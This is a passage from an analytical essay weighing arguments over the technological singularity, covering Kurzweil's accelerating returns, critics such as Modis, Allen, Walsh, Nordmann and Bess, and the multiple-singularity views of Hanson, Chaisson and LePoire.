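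This rule fails badly for computing. Computers had changed most offices long before 2012, yet computing per dollar rose about 300-fold between 2012 and 2023, at the pace Kurzweil reported in 2024. Computing per dollar is a different measure from transistors per processor, but Modis applied his limit to every variable that might contribute to a singularity. The comparison with the tree fails because a technology's effect on society depends on its size, not on how close it is to an unknown ceiling.

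Modis also announced in 2005 that the internet boom was over and that American users had reached their ceiling of 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put the figure at around 92% and still rising, though they note that Modis had called his forecast notional. They think an S-curve suits a share of a population, which cannot exceed 100%. But someone who fits an S-curve to the whole history of technology has assumed the ceiling they set out to prove.

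World population shows how much the choice of dates matters. Modis fits one S-curve to the years 1900 to 2009, on a chart whose scale stops at ten billion people. He fits another to the years since Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, give or take 75%. He also says that population has reached 23% of that ceiling, but six billion is only a third of one per cent of it. He doesn't dismiss the larger number, because a new series of S-curves might follow the present one, which is very close to what Kurzweil says about technology.

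Kurzweil answers Modis by pointing to the succession of paradigms. Modis replies that such a series itself follows a larger S-curve. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and the waves together form one S-curve. In such a series, the steps get longer and bigger up to the middle of the large curve, then shorter and smaller. Modis imagines a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. From this, the worker could infer that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted.

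Kurzweil takes shorter intervals between paradigms as a sign of acceleration, while Modis takes them as a sign of exhaustion. The size of the steps should settle the question, because steps shrink as growth nears a ceiling. In computing they have not yet shrunk. Integrated circuits have also lasted longer than relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors put together. Modis's scheme places lengthening life cycles in the first half of the large curve. They also fit poorly with Kurzweil's view, because he expects each paradigm to be shorter than the last.

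The whole chain could level off if physics forbids further progress, though by Kurzweil's estimate that won't happen this century. People might also stop wanting more. Modis points out that nobody asks for thinner pocket calculators any longer, and he expects computing to end up at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. Demand is a good point on which to challenge Kurzweil, because his second level of exponential growth requires people to spend ever more on computers. But 10²⁵ is still a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, so the world could become very strange even if growth stopped there.

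The chain would also end if no successor were ready, or if finding each successor took more resources than the last one had yielded. Kurzweil (2006) partly concedes this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, an answer to the writer Kevin Kelly. He says that anyone who extends an exponential must check that the paradigms to support it "are available and will not saturate". Past successions therefore can't guarantee the next one, and Kurzweil has to name a candidate each time, as he did with three-dimensional circuits. His reply defeats Modis's claim that the ceiling is close, but it doesn't establish a law. Neither man's curves can show how long the S-curves take to flatten, which, according to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil says is his only disagreement with Modis.

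### The complexity brake

In October 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that software, more than chips, would delay the singularity Kurzweil forecast. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their premises. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to produce human-level AI by 2045.

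They focused mostly on understanding the brain, where they saw a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so the work gets harder as knowledge grows. Each advance requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They thought copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem. Nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, they argued in a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, without also knowing how the parts work together. According to a passage in *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that a singularity "might one day occur", but only after a very long time.

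Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument against this type of objection, which he had used in the 2006 reply to Kelly, is that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. The design is in the genome, which compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He puts the complexity of the finished brain about a billion times higher. He had already told Edge that the brain is "not of infinite complexity".

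The genome argument does show that the brain's complexity has a limit. But it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone will fully understand the brain, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from what it produces. A genome also builds a brain only inside a living cell and a growing body, which contribute information that Kurzweil's count of bytes leaves out. Kurzweil's deadline for modelling all the brain's regions has passed and neuroscientists have not come close, so Allen and Greaves were right about the brain.

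They were wrong about how much AI depended on it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that a singularity doesn't require understanding, because people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. He was right, but for a different reason. Engineers took the third route and trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, with no detailed model of the brain and only a limited grasp of what the networks had learned.

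Allen's example of what AI couldn't do is already outdated. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* recalls it as inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, and guesses that a machine able to do this would not be far from human-level AI. Language models have made such inferences routinely for years. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. A high score in mathematics doesn't make a system equal to people at everything, but the brake on neuroscience clearly did not stop AI. The more general worry that research gets harder as it advances also applies to AI research, and the failure of Allen's example doesn't refute it.

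### Superhuman machines without a runaway

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepts that machines will surpass people but still expects no singularity (*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, 2016). In 2016 he thought superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that such machines would then improve themselves exponentially. He is arguing against Good's intelligence explosion more than Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, but Kurzweil still has to answer him because he relies on machine intelligence to keep the trend going.

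Two of Walsh's six arguments are strong. In the "meta-intelligence" argument, he distinguishes between doing a task well and improving one's own ability to learn. By 2016 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had made computers far better at recognising speech and images. None of those systems had improved deep learning itself, and every advance in the method had taken people hard work. Humans also find it difficult to improve their own ability to learn. Average intelligence, measured without the usual adjustment that keeps the mean IQ at 100, has risen only slowly over a century. In response, Kurzweil does little more than assert that a machine with human abilities will be able to improve its own design.

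The distinction is sound, but it rules out a runaway only as long as machines can't do AI research. Research also consists of tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, and machines now do a good deal of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. Outside researchers got a less impressive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally done the work rejected both results. Walsh's evidence from 2016 is out of date, although nobody has yet shown a system that improves itself without people.

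The other strong argument is Walsh's "diminishing returns" argument. Suppose the first redesign makes a system 50% more intelligent, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, so the system never gets past double its starting level. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, the total has no limit, but the system would need about 37 million redesigns to reach ten times its starting level, so there is still a ceiling for practical purposes.

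Kurzweil's feedback loop avoids this slowdown only if better tools outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Walsh says that most AI systems have shown diminishing returns so far, but he offers no measurements, so his argument shows that growth could level off without establishing the actual rate of progress.

The other four are weaker:

- **The "fast thinking dog".** A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, so faster chips don't by themselves bring intelligence. Kurzweil agrees that hardware isn't sufficient. The example also depends on choosing an animal that can't do research at any speed. A machine as capable as a good scientist would be a different matter if it could do a century's work in a year.
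- **The "anthropocentric" argument.** Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point for a runaway. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expects an explosion on the day a machine passes the Turing test. But he allows that some other level might be a tipping point, and the ability to do AI research is an obvious candidate.
- **The "limits of intelligence".** Physics limits any thinking machine, and intelligence may have limits of its own, like the 100 to 250 stable relationships that people can keep up. Walsh admits that humans may be nowhere near such a limit. A computer also doesn't have to fit inside a skull.
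- **"Computational complexity".** If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time, so exponential progress in hardware brings only steady progress on the problem. Some problems no computer can solve at all. People face the same mathematics, though, and get by with approximate methods. Walsh would need to show that designing better AI is one of the problems where these methods fail.

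Walsh also points out that intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether its growth counts as exponential depends on the scale. He calls this a quibble, but it deserves more weight, because a claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or level off means little until someone says how they would measure it. Kurzweil avoids this problem by counting calculations per second, which measures the hardware rather than intelligence.

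### Progress in what?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, of Darmstadt Technical University, raised the problem of measuring technological progress in general. In *Singular Simplicity*, he compares his own life with his grandmother's (Nordmann, 2008). She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, and she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, mainly saw computers get faster, along with the arrival of the birth-control pill and the moon landings. He concludes that progress had, if anything, slowed.

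Readers who disagreed posted their own lists under the article. One list included dozens of changes since about 1957, from container shipping and pacemakers to satellite navigation. No list can settle the question, because the answer depends on who draws it up and on whether a pacemaker counts for as much as a telephone. The mortality figure is better evidence because nobody had to choose the inventions. But child mortality can't fall below zero, so its decline will slow however fast medicine advances. After a fall of 80%, even ending child mortality completely would lower the rate by only a quarter as much.

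Nordmann's more damaging objection is that enthusiasts take Moore's law, which describes chips, and apply it to fields where progress depends on something else. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts inferred that this method would be as fast as speech by 2020. The figures don't support that date. If the rate kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would overtake speech by about 2013, and if it grew by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020. Nordmann points out that the main obstacle was how hard users had to concentrate, rather than the number of bits they could send. To overcome it, researchers would need to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes.

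The "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from one drop of blood, has a similar problem. Nordmann accepts that the number of measurements may soar, but he says doctors already have more physiological data than they can use. More data will do little for patients until biology and pathology advance enough to make use of it.

Kurzweil answers that exponential growth often has little visible effect until late. In the 2006 reply he describes the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubling from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, when only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the same exponential growth took the network from 10 million nodes to 20 million, and this time it changed the world. That explains why Nordmann might have noticed little by 2008, but not why progress in chips should carry over to medicine or transport, where the obstacles are different. For that,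 Kurzweil needs machine intelligence to do the biology as well as the computing. Until it does, his best curves are evidence only about information technology.

### A century in eight hours

The historian Michael Bess extends Kurzweil's figures for general progress until they become ridiculous. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to one of his books, Bess starts from Kurzweil's claim that the world will repeat all the progress of the twentieth century in fourteen years, and then again in seven. He keeps halving the interval, to 3.5 years, then 1.75, and so on. At the fifteenth step, less than thirty years from the start, all the change of the twentieth century would take about eight hours.

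Intervals that keep halving imply a finite-time singularity, in this case 28 years after the start. But Kurzweil gave only the first two intervals, fourteen years and seven years, and Bess added the "and so on". In Kurzweil's usual version, the pace of progress doubles every ten years, so the intervals shrink much more slowly. The table shows how long each further "twentieth century" of progress would take, counting from 2000.

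| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bess's halving | 14 years | 7 years | 3.5 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 years | about 8 hours, in 2028 |
| Pace doubles every ten years | 12.5 years | 6.6 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | about 11 months, in 2044 |

The mistake is easy to make because the first two intervals are similar in both rows. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, a century's worth of progress would not happen in eight hours until about 2145.

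Kurzweil told Kelly that "discussions of infinity are not relevant" to what he means, and he is right for this version of his claim. But Bess's sequence matches the hyperbolic version that Kurzweil's algebra also allows. Anyone who prefers that version has to explain what stops the growth before 2028.

The slower row isn't entirely reassuring either, because a twentieth century's worth of progress every eleven months would still have to pass through laboratories, factories and parliaments. People need time to build a power station or run a clinical trial, however quickly they design it. Kurzweil answers that enhanced people and machines will do the work, so his forecast for general progress depends on his forecast for intelligence.

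Bess adds that every exponential in the physical world exhausts or disrupts itself, and compares technology to a nuclear chain reaction. He says the doubling runs for "many hundreds of cycles", but a kilogram of uranium-235 has only enough atoms for about 81, so the reaction stops even sooner than he thinks. A chain reaction that ends can still cause an explosion that destroys a city, so even a proof that growth must end would leave open how much happens before it does.

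### From trend to destiny

Bess's second complaint is that Kurzweil treats history as if its outcome were settled from the start, like an acorn growing into an oak. Nobody could check such a claim without standing outside history. Bess also thinks it ignores how close Kennedy and Khrushchev came to nuclear war in 1962. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" that human stupidity could still undo, rather than Kurzweil's steady progress with occasional setbacks.

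Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, trace how the trend became a doctrine. Kurzweil began with computer hardware, extended the pattern back to the beginning of the universe, and finally described the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. In 2001 he called the Singularity "our destiny". The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also says that he offers the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Fisher and Severini are almost as critical of Modis, who they think also forces very different processes into one curve.

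They also describe an earlier law of this kind, whose failure is a reason for caution. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the repeated doubling of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction stopped doubling. Adams had no theory of why the doubling should continue, and his law gave no indication that it would stop.

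Kurzweil has sometimes sounded just as certain. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes him as saying in January 2020, "You can't stop the river of advances". He added that ethical debates are like stones that the water runs around, and that they had not held up any of the technologies for even a week. Nuclear power, which was not among the technologies he listed, is a counterexample. Modis writes that it spread abnormally fast in the 1970s until public opposition slowed it considerably.

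In his more careful passages, Kurzweil's forecast depends on events rather than destiny. In 2006 he made it conditional on new paradigms being available, and his warning about human survival in the 2024 book also makes it conditional. The charge therefore undermines his certainty but doesn't refute the forecast, since a trend can continue for another twenty years without being inevitable.

Belief in the trend can also help keep it going. Nordmann attributes part of the success of Moore's law to the chip industry, which adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to stay on schedule. Fisher and Severini fear the same effect with AI, because companies and governments that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first. If it arrives, their belief will be a large part of the reason.

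## The case that there are several singularities, past and future

Kurzweil and the critics who expect S-curves usually argue about whether one singularity is coming. In 2011, Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas published a paper on how many singularities there are, which MIT's *Publications* lists as *How Many Singularities are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?* A later study of technological revolutions, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, places the paper among the discussions of Kurzweil's singularity. Magee came to the subject from engineering, after working at Ford from 1966 to 2001. MIT's *Biographic Information* lists predicting "important discontinuities in technological change" as one of the main aims of his research. He and Heebyung Koh also won a prize for measuring how fast information technology improves.

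Other writers count more than one singularity, but they don't count the same events. Robin Hanson counts changes in the growth rate of the economy, Eric Chaisson counts milestones in the history of the universe, and David LePoire looks for the midpoints of S-curves.

### Farming and industry

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looks for long periods in which the economy doubles at roughly fixed intervals, and treats each switch to faster doubling as a singularity. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he starts with our hunter-gatherer ancestors, whose numbers rose from roughly 10,000 to 4 million over about two million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every quarter of a million years if growth was steady. About 10,000 years ago a few of these people settled to farm, and the farming population then doubled every 900 years or so.

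Hanson had already estimated these rates more formally in 1998, using a series for world output covering the last two million years. Sandberg reports that a sum of four exponentials fitted the series well, and better than a hyperbola did. Hanson got a better fit still by combining three exponentials with a formula that lets one way of producing things gradually substitute for another. These three exponentials correspond to hunting, farming and industry.

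| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Times as fast as the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 144 |

Each switch took less time than the older economy needed to double. These changes fit the ordinary idea of a singularity fairly well. Someone who knew everything about how hunting bands grew could not have used that knowledge to predict how fast farming villages would multiply. Of the quantitative models Sandberg reviewed, only Hanson's puts several singularities in the past.

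Hanson thinks there may have been two more. In a passage quoted in *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), he lists "perhaps five eras", in which the universe, brains, the hunting economy, the farming economy and the industrial economy each doubled at fixed intervals. Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Five eras make four transitions, but the first two eras measure the expansion of space and the size of animal brains rather than the economy, so ratios involving their growth rates have no obvious meaning. Hanson says the transitions become more speculative the further back he looks.

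Even the hunting era's doubling time is uncertain. Hanson's 2008 figure is based on the population at the start and end of the era, and assumes that growth in between was "fairly steady". The same two numbers would fit a population that stayed level for a million years and then grew twice as fast. Nobody doubts that farmers multiplied faster than hunters, but Hanson also wants to establish that the growth rate was constant within each era, and for the hunting era he has mostly assumed this.

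### A third switch?

If the next switch resembles the earlier ones, growth will speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, so after the switch it would double every five weeks to five months. Hanson's formula assigns a doubling time of 6.3 years to the industrial mode alone, and starting from that would give 9 to 38 days. That starting point is too fast, because it implies growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never reached.

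The date is even less certain. Sandberg explains that Hanson derives it by assuming that each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, which puts the next switch in the twenty-first century. The hunting economy had about nine doublings and the farming economy about eleven. At 23 years each, nine to eleven industrial doublings take roughly 210 to 260 years. If they began in 1800, they would end between about 2010 and 2060, or later, since growth was slower than 3% for much of the nineteenth century. With the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, the industrial mode would have ended before 1870.

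Hanson is extrapolating from two ratios, 246 and 144. If the logarithms of such ratios follow a bell curve, as statisticians usually assume for quantities that multiply, the standard formula gives a 50% chance that the next ratio lies between about 120 and 300. The 95% range is much wider, from one half to about 68,000, and a ratio of one half would mean that growth slowed down. Two transitions can suggest a pattern, but they can't rule out many alternatives, and the calculation also assumes that there will be a third transition.

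Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on the pattern. In another model from 1998, which Sandberg also describes, computers at first complement human workers and make skilled people more valuable. As the price of machine intelligence falls, machines begin to replace people, and human wages fall along with the price of computers. Annual growth rises to at least ten times today's rate, and the economy doubles in months rather than years. One reason is that factories can build machine workers whenever there is demand, while a human worker takes about twenty years to grow up. Another is that Hanson assumes computer technology improves faster than other technology. He leaves out any effect of the faster economy on the pace of invention, which would speed up growth further.

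This is better evidence for a third switch than the two ratios are, because it gives a reason why growth should jump. It also shows how much the result depends on machines that can substitute for people across the economy. If machines can do nine tenths of the work but need a person for the rest, people remain the bottleneck and the machines are still complements. The size of the jump in the model also need not match the historical pattern. An economy that doubled every six months would be growing about 47 times as fast as today's, which is below Hanson's range of 60 to 250.

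A third model from the same year gives a much later date. Normally people's impatience limits how much they save, but if returns on investment became high enough, they would save nearly everything and total wealth would be the only limit. Hanson thought the economy might enter this faster mode "near the year 2150". The result requires finely tuned values for both the savings rate and the share of returns that investors keep. His methods therefore give dates for the next singularity that are up to a century and a half apart.

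The writer Calum Chace expects two singularities, because he thinks automation could upset society in its own right. In *Two Singularities*, he argues that capitalism and liberal democracy have served people very well for a couple of centuries, but he isn't convinced that they would continue to do so once machines did most of the work. He finds it hard to see what could replace them, or how anyone could make the change without turmoil, and calls this prospect an "economic singularity". It would require machines that could take over most jobs, but not superhuman ones. Still, the same machines might cause both singularities within a few years of each other, and a historian might later describe them as one event with political consequences.

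### Milestones of the universe

Hanson's singularities are rare and belong mostly to human history, but Chaisson, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, thinks singularities are common. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) uses the word for any major evolutionary milestone and finds many between the big bang and the present. He considers it "entirely reasonable" that people will soon merge with machines or give way to them, though he thinks the two might simply coexist. In his view, such a change would be neither more nor less significant than many earlier ones, such as the emergence of life.

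Chaisson supports this with energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. He applies it to everything from galaxies to jet engines. He prefers it to information, which Kurzweil uses to describe history, because he finds information hard to define and harder to measure. The Sun gives out a vast amount of energy, but it is so massive that only about 0.0002 watts flow through each kilogram. A human body uses about 130 watts, or 2 watts per kilogram. The figures below are Chaisson's, converted from astronomers' units.

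| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | about 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherers, 300,000 years ago | 3 |
| Farmers, 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| Industrial society, from two centuries ago | 50 |
| People in the most developed countries today | 200 |
| Cars | 100 |
| Jet aircraft | about 3,000 |

The figures rise as newer kinds of system appear, and they rise fastest in human culture, more slowly in biology, and slowest among stars and galaxies. Chaisson therefore accepts that change accelerates. But farming and industry look modest on this scale. Farming raised the energy flow about threefold and early industry another fivefold, while Hanson's growth rates jumped by factors of 246 and 144. They can both be right, because Chaisson measures how much energy a society uses and Hanson measures how fast an economy grows.

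It is less clear that the flow of energy measures complexity. Chaisson also assigns about 5 watts per kilogram to playing the violin, 8 to cutting down trees and 20 to riding a bicycle, and he takes these figures as a sign that more complex tasks need more energy. But few people would call cutting down a tree more complex than playing a violin, and the ranking seems to reflect physical effort instead. A jet aircraft also scores about 200 times as high as a human brain.

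A further problem with the figures for society is that Chaisson divides all the energy humanity uses by the mass of human bodies alone, although most of that energy flows through engines and furnaces rather than people. If he counted the mass of everything people have built, including buildings and roads, his figure for modern society would fall a long way, perhaps below the figure for a single human body.

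None of this affects Chaisson's main point very much, because his count of "many" comes from his definition rather than the measurements. A smoothly rising curve doesn't show where one milestone ends and the next begins. Sandberg notes that Chaisson's earlier data show a general rise that human technology has made steeper, with no sign of convergence on a date in the near future. That is evidence against a finite-time singularity, but not against a merger of people and machines, which Chaisson himself thinks plausible.

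Chaisson's claim about significance depends partly on standpoint. If a different kind of system replaces humanity as the most complex one known, this may be one more step for the universe, but it would matter a great deal to humans. Chaisson remarks that the damage to our egos may be the only abnormal thing about it, but people who worry about the change are usually thinking of other losses.

### S-curves inside S-curves

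LePoire, who studies trends in complexity, infers more than one singularity from S-curves, which sceptics use to argue that there will be none. He sorted the major results of physics into fields such as optics, wave theory and quantum mechanics, and plotted the share of each field's results that physicists had found by each date. The curves were roughly S-shaped. He then treated some of the fields as successive stages and fitted one large S-curve to the whole of physics. According to Sandberg, its midpoint falls in 1925.

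If a singularity is the moment when progress is fastest, it falls in the middle of an S-curve, and physics had its singularity about a century ago. Each field within physics also had its own midpoint, so the number of singularities depends on whether we count one for each field or one for physics as a whole.

LePoire's method makes S-curves easy to find. The cumulative share of discoveries on a finished list always reaches 100%, and it traces an S if the discoveries bunch together in the middle. If physicists make important discoveries in a field next year, that field will need a new curve. For physics as a whole, LePoire assumed that progress follows an S-curve and used the data to place it. His date of 1925 is therefore an estimate of where the midpoint lies if there is one, and can't be evidence that one exists.

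The curves for separate fields also don't determine the shape of overall growth. Kurzweil builds an exponential out of successive S-curves, while LePoire builds a larger S-curve out of them. In a 1975 study that Sandberg summarises, François Meyer and Jacques Vallée found that individual technologies followed S-curves on measures such as power and speed, but together grew faster than exponentially, probably along a hyperbola. They didn't believe growth could become infinite, so they expected either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe.

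In *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, LePoire asks what might slow technological growth as a whole. Smartphones can find the best route or search the scientific literature, but they have also brought cybercrime, identity theft and social polarisation, which are harder to deal with than the problems the phones solved. He returns to a question the systems scientist Harold Linstone asked in 1996, whether technology is going too fast or society is responding too slowly. On this view, growth could slow because managing side effects takes more and more work, even if engineers still had plenty of ideas.

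A model of city growth can also produce a singularity. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found in 2007 that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person. Sandberg gives their growth equation as dX/dt = (Y₀/E)X^β − (R/E)X, where X is the size of the city, Y₀ sets how much it produces, R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one unit of it, and E is the amount needed to add one. The exponent β is above 1 because larger cities produce more per person. As long as the city produces more than it needs for maintenance and resources don't run out, it grows faster than exponentially and would become infinite at a finite date.

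Bettencourt and colleagues expect resources to run short first, after which the city would shrink and eventually collapse. Only an innovation that loosens the limit on resources can prevent this. Growth then starts again and heads for another infinity, so another innovation is needed. Each cycle is shorter than the last because its length is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the size of the city when the cycle begins. If β is 1.15 and the city doubles in every cycle, each one lasts about 90% as long as the one before. All the cycles together last about ten times as long as the first, so innovations would have to become infinitely frequent by a fixed date. The model therefore contains an endless series of avoidable singularities leading to a final, unavoidable one. In practice, innovations would fail to arrive on time long before then.

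### Nine meanings, nine counts

Hanson, Chaisson and LePoire disagree about how many singularities there are largely because they use the word for different events. The table lists Sandberg's nine meanings of "technological singularity" and some of the people who use them.

| Meaning | What happens | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
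| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | An intelligence greater than any human's appears | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge |
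| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains and more instability, until a crisis changes how the system works | Didier Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes the middle of an S-curve and starts to slow | Modis, the *Extropian FAQ* |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time | few, if any |

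Several of these could happen without the others. Change can accelerate for centuries without producing a superintelligence, and machines that improve at a steady pace could still overtake people. Turchin's phase transitions include one that involved no technology and nothing that anyone would call intelligence, when single cells joined into multicellular organisms. The cells came under a shared system of control, specialised and grew to depend on the whole.

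A prediction horizon doesn't need technical progress either. The physicist Kay Hamacher showed this with an old economic model in which producers decide how much to make based on the last price, and that amount sets the next price. Depending on how supply and demand respond, the price can settle, oscillate, or become chaotic. When it is chaotic, small errors in an observer's knowledge grow exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess. A chaotic market therefore meets the definition in the table, though Vinge had something grander in mind.

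Other meanings depend on one another. An intelligence explosion is a special case of self-improving technology, and if it continues for long enough, it will produce a superintelligence. Progress can't become infinite unless it accelerates first. A quantity that has passed its inflexion point and stays on its S-curve can't go to infinity, so the inflexion-point and infinite-progress meanings can both apply only if they refer to different quantities. For example, physics could have slowed after 1925 while computing was still speeding up.

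Modis has written a paper on why the Singularity cannot happen. Yet if a singularity is defined as the inflexion point of an S-curve, he thinks one is happening about now, since he places the present near the middle of a very large S-curve. He and Kurzweil can agree that change is now exceptionally rapid, but Kurzweil expects it to get even faster, while Modis expects it to slow down.

Sandberg adds distinctions that affect the count. A singularity might be local, when one machine or a small group pulls ahead of everyone else, or global, when the whole economy changes. It might happen on the timescale of computers, human lives or long stretches of history. If ten laboratories each built a self-improving machine, they would produce ten local singularities, even if economic statistics later showed only one.

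He also points out that historical data can test only some of the nine. A long record of growth is relevant if the singularity results from a process already under way. It can do little to support or refute an intelligence explosion, which would begin with a kind of machine that didn't exist in the period the data covers. So Hanson's two past transitions are not evidence for Good's theory, nor is the smooth growth of computing evidence against it.

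### The industrial revolution and human-level AI

The industrial revolution's main effects on growth are well known. Most writers expect the next singularity to follow from human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task about as well as a skilled person. Whether either event counts as a singularity depends on the definition.

In an article for *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that "human existence on this planet will be irreversibly altered", and in which people combine their brainpower with that of machines. The industrial revolution altered human existence and has not been reversed, but it is in the past, and people did not merge with machines. Human-level AI doesn't qualify either, because Kurzweil treats it as a step on the way to the merger. Of these events, only the one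 he predicts for 2045 meets his definition. If the definition didn't require a merger or a future date, the industrial revolution would also count, and human-level AI probably would too.

| Definition | Industrial revolution | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's, in full | No | No, a precursor |
| Kurzweil's, without the merger and the future date | Yes | Probably |
| Hanson's growth modes | Yes, growth became 144 times as fast | Only if output soon doubles every five months or less |
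| Accelerating change | Yes | Only if progress speeds up |
| Self-improving technology | Yes | Yes, once it designs other machines |
| Intelligence explosion | No | Only if each improvement outweighs the difficulty of the next |
| Superintelligence | No | Not at first |
| Prediction horizon | Arguable | Arguable |
| Phase transition | Yes | Probably |
| Complexity disaster | No | Only if it leads to a crisis |
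| Inflexion point | No, growth sped up | Nobody could know until later |
| Infinite progress | No | No |

Some of these answers are open to dispute. The industrial revolution counts as self-improving technology because steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools. A stricter definition might also require the technology to design its own improvements. The prediction horizon depends on what someone wants to predict, since a merchant in 1700 could not have foreseen railways but could have correctly predicted that people in 1900 would still trade, marry and go to war.

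By Hanson's definition, only one of this pair of events has been a singularity so far. Human-level AI would be the second only if economic output began growing much faster. An AI that wrote excellent software and proved difficult theorems while the economy grew by 5% a year would not be a singularity in his sense, though the Singularity Institute might count it as one if it outdid every human. If farming is included, Hanson counts two past singularities and perhaps one to come. If the growth of the universe and of brains also counts, the past total rises to four. Chaisson counts many more.

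### Which part of the dispute is about words

Kurzweil and Hanson agree that the industrial revolution transformed the world. If Kurzweil also agreed to call it a singularity, he would not have to change any of his forecasts. Much of the dispute over the number of singularities is therefore about wording, and the writers could settle that part by saying which of the nine meanings they had in mind. Whether the next singularity will matter more than the earlier ones isn't quite a question of wording, but measurements won't settle it either, because people can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about how much it matters.

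Fisher and Severini argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, rather than over the technologies themselves. This describes the dispute between Chaisson and Kurzweil well, since they differ little over what machines will do but fit it into different stories about the universe.

This is less true of Hanson and Kurzweil, who make different claims about how growth works. In Hanson's account, the growth rate stays roughly constant within an era and then jumps. Sandberg observes that this contradicts the claim that innovation and growth have been accelerating recently. Kurzweil says that the general pace of progress doubles every ten years, with no flat stretches. They can't both be right about the same quantity, but Hanson measures economic output and Kurzweil has never settled on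 a unit for progress in general. They would have to agree on what to measure before either could prove the other wrong.

If the pace of change doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil claims, some broad measure of human life should show a clear acceleration well before 2045. Hanson's transitions would give much less warning, because each past transition took less time than the economy before it took to double, and today's economy doubles in about 23 years. Another decade of ordinary growth would therefore be a serious problem for Kurzweil's view but only weak evidence against Hanson's.

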